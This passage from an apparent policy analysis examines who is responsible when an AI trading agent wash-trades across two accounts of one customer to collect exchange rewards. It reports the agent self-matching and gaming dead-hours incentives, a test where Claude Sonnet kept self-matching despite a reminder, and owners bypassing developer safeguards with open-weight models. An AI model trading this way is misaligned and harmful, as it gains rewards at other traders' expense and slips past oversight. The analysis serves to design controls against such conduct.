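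An exchange could reasonably reply that it can't withhold payment from an owner it can't identify, so it needs that information. EU brokers have to supply trading venues with a code for the client behind each order. If US exchanges received a similar code for every customer, they could link the two accounts without learning the customer's name. This wouldn't stop people who borrow accounts, but it would catch the agent in the example, which isn't hiding anything.

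### The model's developer

If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer handles the customer's instruction, the reward program's terms and the orders to both brokers. It may therefore have the best evidence that one person controls both accounts. But it may still not know about the trades, because the orders are a few lines among a huge number of requests and most of them look ordinary on their own.

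Developers use three main methods to limit misuse, and each has problems when a customer tells an agent to earn rewards. One is a usage policy, which typically forbids fraud and other illegal activity and lets the developer close an offender's account. But the customer's instruction isn't illegal, and the customer may not know that the agent has started wash trading. Closing the account later also doesn't compensate the traders who lost part of their rewards.

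Refusals work better when the customer asks for something clearly wrong, as in TradeGauntlet, than when the request looks ordinary. The better time to refuse is when the agent is about to fill its own order, because it then has access to both accounts and doesn't need to guess what the customer intended.

Developers could train models to check for self-matches. In TradeGauntlet, a reminder about conduct made Claude Sonnet's self-matches rarer but didn't eliminate them, so training might also help but probably wouldn't be reliable enough alone. A small program between the model and the brokers could compare orders across all connected accounts and reject any that would trade against each other. The developer could supply this program with the tools that connect the model to brokers.

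Such a program would stop the self-matches but not dead-hours gaming, and a model trained to refuse dead-hours gaming would also refuse honest work in quiet markets. Developers can't test for every problem before releasing a model, because exchanges keep creating new reward programs. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) similarly criticizes financial firms' usual practice of validating a model once as inadequate for systems whose behavior changes.

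The argument for making model developers responsible is that many agents use the same few models. One improvement to a model could change the behavior of thousands of accounts, whereas brokers and exchanges would have to find the problem separately in each market. Developers also earn money from this use and know more about their models than customers do. However, an owner can avoid the developer's safeguards by running an open-weight model on a private computer, where the developer can't see or control what it does. Developers also can't know every exchange's rules, so a broad duty to prevent market abuse could lead them to block trading altogether.

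US law is unclear on whether developers have any such duty. The analysis on LexBlog discusses whether an agent that chooses trades is giving investment advice and, if so, whether the regulated adviser is the developer, the broker or the company that licenses the tool. The answer could matter a great deal to a customer who loses money. An adviser's main duty is to act in the client's interest, so the answer would matter less in the example, where the client made $3,000 from the wash trades and the people who need protection are the other traders.

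### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff (2024) reminded exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms that their duties don't change when they use AI, even if an outside provider supplies it. Staff suggested that exchanges could use AI to detect wash trading, but the advisory created no binding rules and didn't address who is responsible when a customer's own agent breaks existing ones. Staff said they might revise the advisory as the technology changed, but the CFTC doesn't appear to have withdrawn or replaced it.

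On March 24, 2026, CFTC chair Michael Selig announced a task force to develop rules for AI and autonomous systems, crypto, and prediction markets, according to Orrick's *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force* (2026). He has also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice, Risk.net reported in *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. But the agency was still at an early stage in October, when it planned a panel on whether and how its framework should apply to agents that trade for others, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

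A CFTC proposal published on December 3 could affect the example sooner, although it isn't specifically about AI. It would set standards for incentive programs run by exchanges and clearinghouses, according to AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026), and the public will have 60 days to comment. If the standards prevented exchanges from paying more than a trade costs, they would protect against exploitation by both agents and people.

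In a letter dated June 23, 2026, House Democrats asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, what liability developers have, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They also asked whether the SEC had approved any of the new services, what limits it required, and whether Congress needed to act. They requested written answers to all 13 of their questions by July 31.

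Most of the questions concern protecting customers from bad advice, errors, conflicts of interest or misuse of their data. The lawmakers encouraged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in June 2025, on conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive technology. They asked about market manipulation and many agents making the same trades, but not specifically about agents that collect rewards at other traders' expense. A rule that only required agents to serve their owners' interests would not solve that problem.

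Britain has also relied on existing rules. Its Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra regulations for AI. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the authorities' wait-and-see approach and asked for guidance by the end of the year on AI and the responsibility of senior managers. British rules already make named executives accountable for parts of a financial firm's business, so regulators have someone to question if a broker's own agent trades improperly. The rules are less useful when a customer uses an agent that the broker didn't supply.

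The EU's AI Act places strict requirements on certain high-risk uses, such as deciding whether people can get credit, but it doesn't list trading as one of them. Older EU rules require investment firms to test and control their trading algorithms. Under the same rules, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange is responsible for ensuring that they follow the exchange's rules. This duty is close to the one brokers would need to have in the example, but it usually doesn't cover ordinary online brokerage. It may therefore not apply when a customer connects an agent to a retail account, even though the agent can trade all day without supervision.

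### Dividing the duty

Kurshan and colleagues propose dividing oversight among several layers. A control beside each model would stop forbidden actions within milliseconds, and the firm using the model would run its own checks. Regulators would use software agents to search anonymized data from many firms, and independent auditors would provide another check. The proposal includes a case study of how these layers could contain spoofing.

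In the example, the control beside the model could stop the self-matches before either broker received an order. If the control failed, the regulator's software could combine the two brokers' records, provided the anonymized data kept a common code for the customer. But the proposal is designed mainly for financial firms that can run and maintain their own controls. An ordinary customer would need the broker or developer to provide them.

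A simpler division would give each party the job it can do best. The exchange would design rewards that don't pay for self-trading and take back any undeserved payments. Brokers would investigate accounts that earn rewards without taking real positions, and developers would supply a way to block self-trading across all the accounts their tools connect. The customer would repay undeserved rewards and face penalties for ignoring clear warnings.

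The exchange should be mainly responsible for its own reward program, because it can remove the profit without knowing why the agent traded or who owns the accounts. This argument is weaker for settlement manipulation, where the profit may come from trades on another exchange. It also assumes that regulators can reach the exchange. If a customer runs an open-weight model at home and trades on an anonymous crypto exchange abroad, there may be no broker, and the developer can't see the trades. Other traders would then have to rely on the exchange's own rules and on whatever authorities could prove about the customer.
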